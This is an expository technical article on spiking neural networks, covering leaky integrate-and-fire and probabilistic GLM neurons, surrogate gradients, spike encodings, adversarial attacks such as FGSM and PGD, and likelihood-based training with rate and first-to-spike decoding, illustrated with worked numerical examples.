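# Probabilistic spiking neurons and the adversarial robustness of spiking neural networks

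## Spiking networks and adversarial examples

A spiking neural network is an artificial neural network whose neurons exchange brief, identical pulses, called spikes, instead of real numbers as in an ordinary network. At each discrete time step, a neuron either fires or stays silent, so its activity over T steps is a string of T zeros and ones, called a spike train. The number and positions of the ones carry the information.

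Engineers want spiking networks mainly because they use little energy. On specialised chips a single spike can use as little as a few picojoules, according to Jang, Simeone and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Spiking Neural Networks*, and a silent neuron uses almost no energy. Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning*, list nerve implants, heart and brain monitoring, and drones among the applications. Mistakes in these applications can have serious consequences, and ordinary neural networks are known to often give wrong answers after a small, well-chosen change to the input. Bagheri, Simeone and Rajendran (2018), in *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks*, were the first to test whether spiking networks share this weakness, and found that they do.

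### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

The usual spiking neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron. It holds one internal number, the membrane potential u, and three things happen to that number at each time step. Part of it leaks away, incoming spikes add to it, and if the neuron fired at the previous step, a reset pulls it down. In the form that Eshraghian and colleagues give, with xⱼ(t) for the spike (1) or silence (0) on input j and y(t) for the neuron's own output:

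u(t) = β·u(t − 1) + Σⱼ wⱼ·xⱼ(t) − ϑ·y(t − 1)

y(t) = 1 if u(t) > ϑ, and 0 otherwise

The decay β lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old potential remains after each step. The weight wⱼ is the strength of the connection from input j, and training adjusts it. The threshold is ϑ. *Biologically-Inspired Spike Encoding and Optimization for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) uses β = 0.9 and ϑ = 1, a typical recent choice.

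With those values, a neuron whose single input has weight 0.5 and spikes at every step reaches potentials of 0.5, 0.95 and 1.355. The last is over the threshold, so the neuron fires at step 3. At step 4 the reset subtracts 1, leaving the potential at about 0.72, and the neuron fires again at step 5. If the input spike at step 2 is deleted, the potentials are 0.5, 0.45, 0.905 and 1.31, and the neuron first fires at step 4, one step later than before. Attacks on spike trains are built from changes of this kind.

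Subtracting the threshold is called a "soft" reset. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a "hard" reset, which sets the potential to a fixed baseline after every spike and discards any excess over the threshold. With either reset, the neuron is deterministic, so the same input spikes always give the same output spikes.

### Why the threshold has no useful derivative

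Networks learn by gradient descent. A loss J measures how wrong the output is, and training moves each weight in the direction that lowers J. For a spiking neuron the chain rule gives

dJ/dw = Σₜ dJ/dy(t) · dy(t)/du(t) · du(t)/dw

and the middle factor causes the trouble. The output y is a step function of u. It is flat on both sides of the threshold and jumps at it, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist. In the example above, raising the weight from 0.50 to 0.52 changes every potential and leaves the first five outputs exactly as they were. Somewhere near 0.526 the first spike jumps from step 3 to step 2. The derivative is blind to the approach of that jump, and the product in the chain rule is zero however wrong the output may be.

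The standard remedy is the surrogate gradient, which Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019) describe in detail in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*. The network still runs with its hard threshold and emits zeros and ones, but the backward calculation replaces the threshold's derivative with that of a smooth function. One choice is a triangle such as max(0, 1 − |u − ϑ|), which equals 1 at the threshold and falls to 0 at a distance of 1. A neuron with a potential of 0.95, just short of firing, then gets a useful correction to its weight. Other common shapes are rectangles, exponentials and the slope of a sigmoid. Because many different shapes had worked, Neftci and colleagues judged that the exact shape matters little for training, though no one had yet compared them systematically. With any of these shapes, a neuron whose potential stays far below the threshold gets almost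 no correction.

Surrogate gradients made deep spiking networks practical. Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MPD-SGR* that attackers can also use them, because the calculation used to adjust the weights during training can also be used to find how to change the input. However, a surrogate gradient is only a substitute for the true gradient, so an attack that follows it can change the input in the wrong direction.

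### One pixel on its way in, and a class on its way out

An image is a grid of numbers, so a spiking network needs a way to turn it into input over time. For example, a pixel might have a value of 0.8 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the network might run for 16 steps.

| Encoding | What the network receives from the pixel over 16 steps |
|---|---|
| Rate | 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 (one random draw) |
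| Time | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| Direct | 0.8 at every step |

In rate encoding, a pixel spikes at random at each step, with a probability that increases with its brightness. Papers on deep networks often call this Poisson encoding. Bagheri and colleagues map white to a spike probability of 1/2, so this pixel fires with probability 0.4 and sends 6.4 spikes on average in 16 steps. Presenting the same image again gives a different spike train. The scale is a design choice. *Is Spiking Secure?* (Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues, 2019) caps the probability at 0.2, which would reduce the pixel's average to about 2.6 spikes.

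Time encoding sends exactly one spike per pixel, and brighter pixels send it earlier. That spike is the network's only information about the pixel. In the linear version of Bagheri and colleagues, white fires at step 1 and black at step 16, so this pixel fires at step 4. Many other designs use a logarithmic relation between brightness and spike time.

Direct encoding skips the conversion. The first layer of neurons receives 0.8 at every step and produces the spikes itself. With a weight of 0.5, the LIF neuron described above would collect 0.4 per step, reach 1.084 at step 3 and fire. This encoding is deterministic and loses no information before the first layer. Eshraghian and colleagues warn that converting ordinary data into spikes almost always lowers accuracy, though in their experience rate codes lower it less than time codes.

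A classifier usually has one output neuron per class, and a decoding rule turns the output spikes into an answer. Rate decoding picks the neuron that fires most often. First-to-spike decoding picks the one that fires first, which allows an early answer with few spikes. The two rules can give different answers. If the neuron for the digit 5 fires at steps 3 and 12, and the neuron for the digit 7 fires at steps 5, 8, 11 and 14, rate decoding gives 7 and first-to-spike decoding gives 5. An attacker could change the first-to-spike answer to 7 by suppressing the single spike at step 3, while rate decoding would still give 7.

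### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. Random noise of the same size usually does far less damage. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum to explain the difference. Random changes to the inputs tend to cancel out, but if each change has the same sign as its weight, they all increase the sum. The total increase is εmn, where ε is the size of the change to each input, m is the average weight magnitude and n is the number of inputs. For a neuron with 784 input pixels and an average weight magnitude of 0.05, changing each pixel by 0.031 in this way increases the sum by about 1.2, which is more than the threshold of the LIF neuron above.

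How well an attacker can line up the changes depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters. For a spiking network, Bagheri and colleagues assume that the attacker also knows the encoding and decoding rules. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs. One black-box method is to compute an adversarial example on a different model and hope that it transfers to the target.

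White-box attacks should be stronger than black-box attacks, so a test in which they are weaker is probably flawed. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) examined an image classifier trained partly on one-step attacks. The classifier misclassified 26.6% of the one-step examples computed on itself and 36.3% of those computed on another model. Training had made its gradient less useful to the white-box attack, so the classifier was much less robust than the white-box result suggested.

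The one-step attack in its basic form is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. With c for the correct class, it computes

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, c))

The gradient ∇ₓ J shows how the loss responds to each pixel. FGSM keeps only its sign and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. A spiking network with direct encoding receives each pixel at every time step, so the pixel's gradient sums contributions from all T steps, each computed with surrogate derivatives.

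FGSM trusts a gradient measured at one point. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, takes many smaller steps of size α and measures the gradient afresh each time:

x(k + 1) = Π[ x(k) + α · sign(∇ₓ J(x(k), c)) ]

The projection Π moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. With ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) and α = 0.01, the pixel of brightness 0.8 can move to 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, but a fourth step in the same direction stops at 0.831. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. PGD is still the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness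 of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

Work on spiking networks often uses two attack variants, RFGSM and APGD. RFGSM takes a small random step before its single gradient step, because the gradient at the original image can be misleading. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced APGD, a version of PGD that halves the step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.

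Measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used. Wang and colleagues trained a 16-layer spiking network without any defence on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 93.3% of the unaltered test images correctly. With changes of at most 8/255 per pixel, accuracy fell to 31.2% under RFGSM, to 14.1% under FGSM and to zero under seven steps of PGD. The one-step attacks alone would have wrongly suggested that the network had some robustness. Accuracy under a given attack is therefore only an upper limit on accuracy against the strongest possible attack. Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 published defences for ordinary networks with a stronger set of attacks, and in all but one case they measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported.

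### Two budgets with one name

Every attack needs a limit on how much the attacker can change an image, since otherwise the attacker could swap it for another. Papers on spiking networks use ε for two different limits, so their values cannot be compared directly.

In most deep-network papers, the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε. The attacker changes the image before it reaches the encoder. Image files usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the common budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight grey levels per pixel.

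Bagheri and colleagues define ε as the fraction of entries in the input spike trains that the attacker may change. This attacker acts after the encoder and directly changes zeros to ones or ones to zeros. Their 256-pixel images give 2,048 entries over 8 time steps, so ε = 10/2048 allows ten changed spikes. Over 16 steps the same ε would allow twenty, which is a good reason to state the number of spikes instead.

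The two limits have different effects on the pixel of brightness 0.8. Under time encoding with 16 steps, changing the brightness by 8/255 shifts the ideal firing time by less than half a step. If the encoder rounds to the nearest step, the spike stays at step 4 and the attack on this pixel has no effect. An attacker who alters the spikes after encoding can remove the pixel from the input by deleting its spike, which uses one unit of the budget. Moving the spike to another step uses two units, one for the deletion and one for the addition.

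Under rate encoding the comparison is less one-sided. A change of 8/255 moves a pixel's expected count by only a quarter of a spike over 16 steps, but across all 256 pixels the shifts can add up to about 64 spikes, about three times the 20 that an ε of 10/2048 would allow. The spike attacker can still choose the steps at which spikes appear or disappear, while the image attacker cannot, because the encoder draws the spikes at random.

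### When the neuron itself is random

The neuron itself can also be random. A probabilistic spiking neuron fires with a probability that rises smoothly with its membrane potential u, commonly along an S-shaped sigmoid curve g(u). Jang and colleagues note that the deterministic neuron is a limiting case, because the curve approaches a hard threshold as it grows steeper.

Neftci and colleagues point out that when neurons fire at random with a known probability, the logarithm of the probability of a whole spike train is differentiable, even though each spike is still all or nothing. An attacker who knows the model can therefore compute how much each change to the input raises the probability of a wrong output, and needs no surrogate gradient if the network has no hidden layers. A defender can train on the same quantity. Also, a small change that would push a deterministic neuron across its threshold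 only alters a random neuron's probability of firing, which is why Wang and colleagues add noise to their neurons as a defence. Random firing could therefore help the attacker, the defender or both.

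## The probability of an output spike train

Calculating the probability of an output spike train requires an exact model of the neuron. Bagheri and colleagues used the generalized linear model (GLM), which Jang and colleagues describe as the most common choice for probabilistic spiking networks. In a GLM, some function of the predicted quantity, here the probability of a spike, is linear in the parameters.

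### From input spikes to a firing probability

Every spike that reaches a GLM neuron changes its potential for a while. The synaptic kernel aⱼ(k) is the change that a spike on input j causes k steps later, so it covers both the strength of the connection and its course over time. The feedback kernel b(k) is the change that the neuron's own spike causes k steps later. A constant, the bias γ, sets how readily the neuron fires when nothing has happened recently. The potential is the sum of all these effects:

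u(t) = Σⱼ Σₖ aⱼ(k)·xⱼ(t − k) + Σₖ b(k)·y(t − k) + γ

The delay k starts at 1, so only earlier spikes count. The neuron then fires at step t with probability

g(u(t)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u(t)))

A potential of 0 gives a firing probability of 1/2, a potential of 2 gives 0.88, and a potential of −2 gives 0.12. The odds of firing are e^u, where u is the potential, so adding to the potential multiplies the odds. An input that adds 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, regardless of the other inputs.

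The LIF neuron with a soft reset can also be described with kernels. Unrolling its usual formula over several steps shows that each input spike adds wⱼ to the potential, each output spike subtracts ϑ, and both effects shrink by the factor β at every step. A GLM neuron with these exponential kernels and a bias of −ϑ has a potential equal to the LIF potential minus ϑ, except that input spikes take effect one step later in the GLM neuron. A hard reset does not fit this form because the amount it subtracts depends on the potential at that moment.

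Jang and colleagues point out that exponential kernels also save memory, because the neuron needs to store only one number per input, which decays at each step and grows when a spike arrives. This number is the input's trace, a filtered record of its past spikes.

### Raised-cosine kernels and refractoriness

An exponential kernel always peaks at the shortest delay. A more flexible design lets training choose the shape. Giving each delay its own weight would do this, but a kernel of 16 steps would then need 16 weights per input. The usual compromise builds each kernel from a few fixed shapes Bₘ, called basis functions, and learns only their weights:

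aⱼ(k) = Σₘ wⱼₘ·Bₘ(k)

Bagheri and colleagues use raised cosines, which come from the analysis of recorded neurons. Each is one full hump of a cosine wave, lifted so that it starts and ends at zero, on a logarithmic time axis:

Bₘ(k) = ½·cos(c·log k − φₘ) + ½ where c·log k is within π of φₘ, and 0 elsewhere

The constant c sets the width of the humps and φₘ sets the position of each peak. Many versions add a constant to k before taking the logarithm. With suitable constants, four humps peak at delays of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps. The hump at 4 has height ½ at delays 2 and 8 and falls to zero at delays 1 and 16. The humps are narrow at short delays and wide at long ones, so the neuron can register the exact time of a recent spike but only the rough time of an older one. If training gives the hump at 8 a large weight and the others zero weight, the neuron has in effect learned a delay of about eight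 steps for that input.

The number of basis functions a network needs depends on its task. Bagheri, Simeone and Rajendran (2017), in *Training Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks with First-to-spike Decoding*, found that rate decoding needed many of them to reach its best accuracy, even on spike trains of only four steps. In most of their later adversarial experiments, they used 16 basis functions for 16 time steps, which does not reduce the number of weights.

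The feedback kernel can be constructed in the same way. It is mainly used to model refractoriness, the short period after a spike when a real neuron is hard to excite again. A negative feedback kernel makes a second spike less likely but still possible. For example, a value of −2 at delay 1 divides the odds of an immediate second spike by 7.4.

Feedback can do more than impose a pause. Weber and Pillow (2016), in *Capturing the Dynamical Repertoire of Single Neurons with Generalized Linear Models*, fitted GLMs to spike trains from the Izhikevich model, a deterministic pair of equations that can imitate many kinds of real neuron. When the simulated neuron fired regularly under a constant input, the fitted feedback kernel stayed strongly negative for about 50 milliseconds. For a neuron that fired in bursts, the kernel had a second, deeper trough roughly 25 to 50 milliseconds after each spike,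 which ended the burst. For a neuron that a brief pulse could switch on, the kernel was positive 5 to 10 milliseconds after each spike, which kept the neuron firing. The GLMs generated spikes at random, but in several of these cases their spike times hardly varied between runs. A probabilistic neuron's output can therefore vary a lot or very little, depending on its parameters.

### The likelihood, step by step

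The chain rule of probability breaks the probability of a whole spike train into one factor per time step:

P(y(1), …, y(T) | x) = Πₜ P(y(t) | all input and output spikes before t)

Once the earlier spikes are known, u(t) is an ordinary number, and the neuron's output at step t is the toss of a coin that lands on "spike" with probability g(u(t)). The factor is therefore g(u(t)) if the train has a spike at t, and 1 − g(u(t)) if it has none. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the log-likelihood:

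log P(y | x) = Σₜ [ y(t)·log g(u(t)) + (1 − y(t))·log(1 − g(u(t))) ]

Skatchkovsky, Jang and Simeone (2020) note in *Spiking Neural Networks* that the negative of this log-likelihood is the binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no classifiers. A GLM neuron is in effect a logistic regression that makes a new prediction at every time step and includes its own past outputs among its inputs. The time steps are not independent, because each output affects later potentials through the feedback kernel, but the product of their probabilities is still exact. The log-likelihoods of several output neurons add up because the neurons spike independently given the past.

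The formula takes the input spikes x as given. In *Noisy output*, Gerstner, Naud and Paninski (2014) likewise distinguish noise in the arriving spikes from noise in the neuron's own firing. Rate encoding generates x from the image by a random draw, so the likelihood is conditional on that particular draw rather than on the image.

This example calculates in full the probability that a neuron with two inputs outputs the spike train 0, 1, 0. All the neuron's kernels last one time step. Its synaptic weights are 2 and −1, its feedback weight is −2, and its bias is −1. Input 1 sends 1, 0, 1 and input 2 sends 0, 1, 0.

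| Step | Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | u | g(u) | Probability of this output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.982 |

At step 1 there is no past, so the potential equals the bias. At step 2 the earlier spike on input 1 adds 2, which gives 2 − 1 = 1. At step 3 the spike on input 2 and the neuron's own spike lower the potential to −1 − 2 − 1 = −4. The spike on input 1 at step 3 comes too late to affect the result. Multiplying the last column gives 0.525, and the log-likelihood is −0.645.

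The same procedure assigns a probability to each of the eight possible outputs:

| Output | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 1 0 | 0.525 |
| 0 0 0 | 0.173 |
| 1 0 0 | 0.173 |
| 1 1 0 | 0.071 |
| 0 0 1 | 0.023 |
| 1 0 1 | 0.023 |
| 0 1 1 | 0.010 |
| 1 1 1 | 0.001 |

The probabilities add up to 1, apart from rounding. The potentials differ from row to row because the feedback in each row comes from that row's output train. For example, for the output 0, 0, 0, the potential at step 3 is −2 instead of −4.

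### How the likelihood changes with a weight

Training needs the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to each weight. For a single time step, the derivative with respect to the potential is

y·g′/g − (1 − y)·g′/(1 − g) = (y − g)·g′ / (g·(1 − g))

where g′ is the slope of the firing curve. The sigmoid's slope is exactly g·(1 − g), so the fraction cancels and y − g remains. The potential in turn changes with a weight in proportion to the trace that the weight multiplies. With zⱼ(t) for the trace of input j, computed from spikes before step t, the gradient is

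∂ log P / ∂wⱼ = Σₜ zⱼ(t)·(y(t) − g(u(t)))

In words, it is the input trace times the difference between the actual and the expected spike. For a feedback weight, the trace comes from the neuron's own past spikes, and for the bias it is always 1.

In the worked neuron, the differences at the three steps are −0.269, 0.269 and −0.018. Input 1 has a non-zero trace only at step 2, so the gradient for its weight is 0.269. Input 2 and the feedback each have a non-zero trace only at step 3, so both of their gradients are −0.018. The gradient for the bias is the sum of all three differences, which is also −0.018. If training adds the full gradient to every parameter, the weight of input 1 rises to 2.269, the other parameters each fall by 0.018, and the probability of 0, 1, 0 rises from 0.525 to 0.561.

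The steps without a spike are as important to this rule as the steps with one. In *Optimal Spike-Timing Dependent Plasticity for Precise Action Potential Firing*, Pfister, Toyoizumi and colleagues first trained a model neuron only to raise its firing rate at one desired moment. Each input spike shortly before that moment strengthened its connection, and the weight grew without limit. When they used the likelihood of the whole spike train, including the steps without a spike, the rule gained a term that weakens the connection.

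Skatchkovsky and colleagues contrast y − g, which measures how wrong the neuron is, with the slope in a surrogate gradient, which measures only how sensitive the neuron is. The difference is largest for a neuron that should fire but has a very low potential. At u = −8, the slope of the sigmoid is 0.0003, while y − g is 0.9997, close to its maximum, so training on the likelihood gives this neuron nearly the largest possible correction.

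### Why the training problem is convex

Bagheri and colleagues state that the negative log-likelihood under rate decoding is convex in the parameters. The reason is short. For one time step, the log-likelihood of a sigmoid neuron simplifies to

y·u − log(1 + e^u)

Its second derivative with respect to u is −g·(1 − g), which is always negative. The potential is linear in the parameters, with the traces as coefficients. If z(t) is the vector of all traces at step t, with a 1 for the bias, the matrix of second derivatives of the whole log-likelihood is

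−Σₜ g(u(t))·(1 − g(u(t)))·z(t)·z(t)ᵀ

This matrix is negative semidefinite, so the negative log-likelihood is convex and every local minimum is also a global one. Unlike in most spiking networks, gradient descent therefore cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

The argument requires every spike in the traces to be part of the training data. Feedback meets this requirement because the neuron's own target spikes are in the data. The argument fails with a hidden neuron, because its spikes are unknown and the likelihood has to sum over all of its possible spike trains. The potential must also be linear in the trained parameters. In a counterexample from vision in *Notes on Generalized Linear Models of Neurons* (Shlens, 2014), a filter is the product of a learned pattern in space and a learned pattern in time, so the potential contains products of parameters and local maxima can appear. For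 the same reason, the raised cosines must keep fixed shapes while their weights change.

Convexity alone does not guarantee a unique maximum, although Shlens also describes the maximum as unique. In the worked neuron, input 2 and the feedback have identical traces, so only the sum of their weights affects the likelihood. There is also no finite optimum. Doubling all the parameters doubles the potentials and raises the probability of 0, 1, 0 to 0.776, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 0.9999. Training on this one example would therefore increase the weights forever. Data in which similar inputs lead to different outputs would stop the growth, as would a penalty on large weights. Bagheri and colleagues stopped training early in their adversarial experiments, which also limits the growth.

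### Three routes to the same neuron

Researchers in different fields arrived at nearly the same model from different starting points. Pfister and colleagues worked in continuous time, with a neuron that can "escape" across its threshold before its potential gets there. Their neuron has no firing probability per step but a firing rate per millisecond:

ρ(u) = ρ₀·e^((u − ϑ)/Δu)

The resting potential is −70 millivolts, the threshold ϑ is −50 millivolts, the width Δu is 3 millivolts, and ρ₀ is one spike per millisecond. This neuron would fire about 1.3 times per second at rest, 20 millivolts below the threshold, and about 370 times per second at 3 millivolts below the threshold. This mechanism is called escape noise.

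The likelihood follows from the coin tosses above if the time steps become very short. In a step of length δ, the neuron fires with probability ρδ and stays silent with probability 1 − ρδ, which is close to e^(−ρδ). Multiplying over all steps and dividing out one factor δ per spike gives a probability density:

p(y | x) = [product of ρ at each spike time] · exp(−∫ ρ(t) dt)

Its gradient again multiplies the input trace by the actual minus the expected firing, with a constant factor of 1/Δu.

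Neuroscientists who analyse recordings use the GLM in the opposite direction, to estimate the kernels from the recorded spikes. In the version that Shlens describes, a stimulus filter replaces the synaptic kernels, a post-spike filter replaces the feedback kernel, and the exponential of the potential gives the rate of a Poisson process, which produces spikes at random moments. Only about 200 spikes are needed to fit a model with 30 parameters. Researchers have fitted such models to cells in the retina, motor cortex, visual cortex and hippocampus.

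The exponential and the sigmoid give nearly the same firing probability when firing is rare. If the expected number of spikes per time step is e^u, the Poisson neuron fires at least once with probability 1 − exp(−e^u). At u = −4 this is 0.0181, compared with 0.0180 for the sigmoid. At u = 1 it is 0.93, compared with 0.73. The two models have the same structure and the same kind of gradient, but they behave differently for neurons that fire often.

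The remaining route starts from an ordinary threshold and adds noise. Ma, Yan and Tang (2023), in *Exploiting Noise as a Resource for Computation and Learning*, add a random number ε to the potential of an LIF neuron at every step. The neuron fires if u + ε exceeds ϑ, that is, if ε exceeds ϑ − u. When the noise is symmetric around zero, this has the same probability as ε being less than u − ϑ, so

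P(spike) = F(u − ϑ)

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the noise, the probability that it falls below a given value. Any symmetric noise thus produces its own firing curve. Ma and colleagues use Gaussian noise in their experiments.

Which noise produces the sigmoid? A computer usually simulates a GLM neuron by drawing a number r evenly between 0 and 1 and emitting a spike if r < g(u). Applying the inverse of the sigmoid to both sides turns the condition into

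log(r / (1 − r)) < u

The left side is a random threshold that follows the logistic distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the Gaussian. At u = 1, r = 0.6 gives a threshold of 0.41 and a spike, while r = 0.8 gives a threshold of 1.39 and no spike. A GLM neuron with the standard sigmoid is therefore exactly a threshold neuron with logistic noise of standard deviation s = π/√3, or about 1.81. *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (Gygax and Zenke, 2024) uses this equivalence to compare random and deterministic neurons directly.

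Near the threshold, a Gaussian with the same standard deviation gives similar firing probabilities. At one unit above the threshold, the probability is 0.71 for the Gaussian neuron and 0.73 for the logistic one. The relative difference is much larger far below the threshold. At eight units below, the logistic neuron fires with probability 0.0003, about 65 times the Gaussian neuron's probability.

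This equivalence holds only if the noise is drawn independently at each step. If the noise stays in the potential and leaks away slowly, as in a real membrane, it accumulates. With β = 0.9 and no resets, its standard deviation settles at 2.3 times that of a single step's noise. Successive steps also share unobserved noise, so the likelihood no longer splits into simple factors. Plesser and Gerstner (2000) showed that escape noise is still a good approximation to such a neuron as long as the input alone would not reach the threshold.

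### When the noise vanishes

Let the neuron fire with probability g(κu), where u is now the distance from the threshold and κ = 1.81/s. As s falls towards zero, κ grows without limit, and the curve approaches the hard threshold of the deterministic neuron.

The deterministic output of the neuron in the worked example is 0, 1, 0. The table shows the probability of that train and of the train 0, 0, 0, which lacks the spike. It also shows the gradient of each log-likelihood with respect to the weight of input 1.

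| Noise s | P(0 1 0) | Gradient | P(0 0 0) | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.81 | 0.525 | 0.27 | 0.173 | −0.73 |
| 0.91 | 0.776 | 0.24 | 0.103 | −1.76 |
| 0.36 | 0.987 | 0.03 | 0.007 | −4.97 |
| 0.18 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | −10.0 |

In the limit, the train that the deterministic neuron produces has probability 1, and every other train has probability 0. The log-likelihood is then either zero, with a zero gradient, or minus infinity, with no gradient. When κ is large but finite, the log-likelihood of a wrong train is close to −κ times the total distance by which the potentials lie on the wrong side of the threshold. Here that distance is 1, which is why the last gradient is −10 at κ = 10. Training or an attack can still use this gradient, as long as the calculation works with logarithms and some noise remains.

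The neuron's average output, by contrast, equals g(κu). Its slope with respect to u is κ/4 at the threshold and shrinks to zero everywhere else as κ grows, which gives the useless derivative of the deterministic neuron again. Gygax and Zenke show that, for a single neuron, the slope of the average output at a finite noise level equals a surrogate derivative of matching shape. A surrogate gradient therefore treats a deterministic neuron as noisy, but only in the backward calculation.

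Training can also move a network towards the deterministic limit, because the weights multiply κ. Doubling all the weights and the bias has the same effect as halving the noise. Gygax and Zenke saw a sign of this in a noisy network whose firing became less variable as they trained it to reproduce one fixed set of output spike trains. When they trained a network to classify spoken digits instead, the variability stayed high. A neuron that is random by design may therefore be nearly deterministic after training, and the value of s alone is not enough to tell whether it is.

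## From spike probabilities to a class decision

The log-likelihood scores one output train of one neuron, but a classifier's training data contain only images and labels, so whoever trains the network must decide which output trains count as correct. With rate decoding, the usual choice is one exact pattern, whereas with first-to-spike decoding it is every pattern in which the correct neuron fires first.

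### A target train for each neuron

For rate decoding, Bagheri and colleagues write the output trains by hand. The neuron of the correct class gets a target train with regular spikes, and every other neuron gets a target of all zeros. Their target has one spike after every three zeros, so over 16 steps it is 0001 0001 0001 0001. With yᵢ for the target of output neuron i, the objective is the sum of the log-likelihoods:

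L = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | x)

Training maximises the sum of L over all training images. Each neuron's parameters appear only in its own term, so the problem splits into an independent convex logistic regression for each class.

In *An Introduction to Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks*, Jang, Simeone and colleagues (2019) trained a network this way to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, with one spike every three steps as the target. Its accuracy rose with the length of the spike trains and approached that of an ordinary network with the same connections.

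The choice between one spike in three and one in four is arbitrary. Skatchkovsky, Simeone and Jang (2021), in *Learning to Time-Decode in Spiking Neural Networks Through the Information Bottleneck*, object to hand-chosen targets in general, because such targets fix the output code before training and limit how the network can use spike timing. In their alternative, an ordinary network learns to decode the output spikes while the spiking network learns its weights.

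### One pattern in place of a majority

Rate decoding only needs the correct neuron to fire most often, but the objective measures the probability of one exact spike pattern. Suppose the correct neuron fires with probability 1/4 at each of 16 steps and the other neurons never fire. The probability of producing an exact target with four spikes is (1/4)⁴ · (3/4)¹², or about 1 in 8,000. But the decision is wrong only if the correct neuron never fires, which has probability 0.75¹⁶, or about 1%.

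The worse classifier can even score better on the objective. Raising the correct neuron's firing probability from 1/4 to 1/2 raises the probability of a right decision from 99% to 99.998%, but makes the target eight times less likely. If the neuron's potential cannot vary between steps, training will bring the firing probability back down to 1/4.

The substitute still works because the target pattern is itself a correct answer. The probability of a correct decision is therefore at least the probability of the target pattern, so increasing the target's probability raises a lower bound on the probability of a correct decision.

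Directly maximising the probability that the correct neuron fires most would require summing over every combination of output trains in which it does. Over 16 steps each neuron has 65,536 possible trains, and with a feedback kernel each train has its own sequence of potentials. *Linear Constraints Learning for Spiking Neurons* (2021) describes a compromise that prescribes only the number of output spikes. Learning can then use informative input whenever it occurs, rather than only near prescribed spike times. This should help under rate encoding, because nothing in the image makes steps 4, 8, 12 and 16 better times to fire than any others.

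### The probability of firing first

First-to-spike decoding needs no substitute. For the correct neuron c to fire first at step t, it must stay silent before t and fire at t, and all the other neurons must stay silent up to and including t. The probability of this is

p(t) = g(u_c(t)) · Π_{t′<t} [1 − g(u_c(t′))] · Π_{i≠c} Π_{t′≤t} [1 − g(uᵢ(t′))]

The first spike cannot come at two different steps, so the probabilities for the separate steps add up. The objective is the logarithm of their sum:

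L = log Σₜ p(t)

This sum has only T terms because only one output history matters, the one in which every output neuron is silent until the first spike. The feedback kernels have no effect before that spike, so they are unnecessary, as Babu, Simeone and Rajendran (2020) point out in *SpinAPS*, a chip design for such networks.

In an example with two output neurons and two time steps, the correct neuron fires with probability 0.4 and the wrong one with probability 0.2 at each step. The correct neuron fires alone at step 1 with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Both stay silent at step 1 with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the correct neuron then fires alone at step 2 with probability 0.32, which adds 0.48 × 0.32 = 0.1536. The total is 0.4736, and its natural logarithm, L, is −0.747. The table lists the remaining outcomes.

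| Outcome | At step 1 | At step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct neuron fires first | 0.32 | 0.1536 | 0.4736 |
| Wrong neuron fires first | 0.12 | 0.0576 | 0.1776 |
| Both fire first, at the same step | 0.08 | 0.0384 | 0.1184 |
| Neither fires | – | – | 0.2304 |

With the same firing probabilities, the correct neuron fires more often than the wrong one with probability 0.4608. If the target for rate decoding were the spike train 0, 1 for the correct neuron and no spikes for the wrong one, the likelihood of that target would be only 0.1536.

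These two neurons can produce 16 output patterns over two steps, and the correct neuron fires first in five of them. Over 16 steps, it fires first in about a third of the 4.3 billion patterns, while only one still counts toward the rate-decoding objective. Bagheri and colleagues later used this difference to explain why first-to-spike decoding withstands added spikes better than rate decoding.

### Ties, silence and stray spikes

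The objective counts it as a failure when output neurons tie or none fires, but a network in use needs a rule for these cases. *Learning First-to-Spike Policies for Neuromorphic Control Using Policy Gradients* (Rosenfeld, Simeone and Rajendran, 2018) used the same sum to train a network that steers an agent across a grid. When several output neurons fire at once, the system picks one at random, and when none fires, the agent does not move. In the two-neuron example, random choice would settle half of the ties correctly and raise the probability of a correct decision to 0.533.

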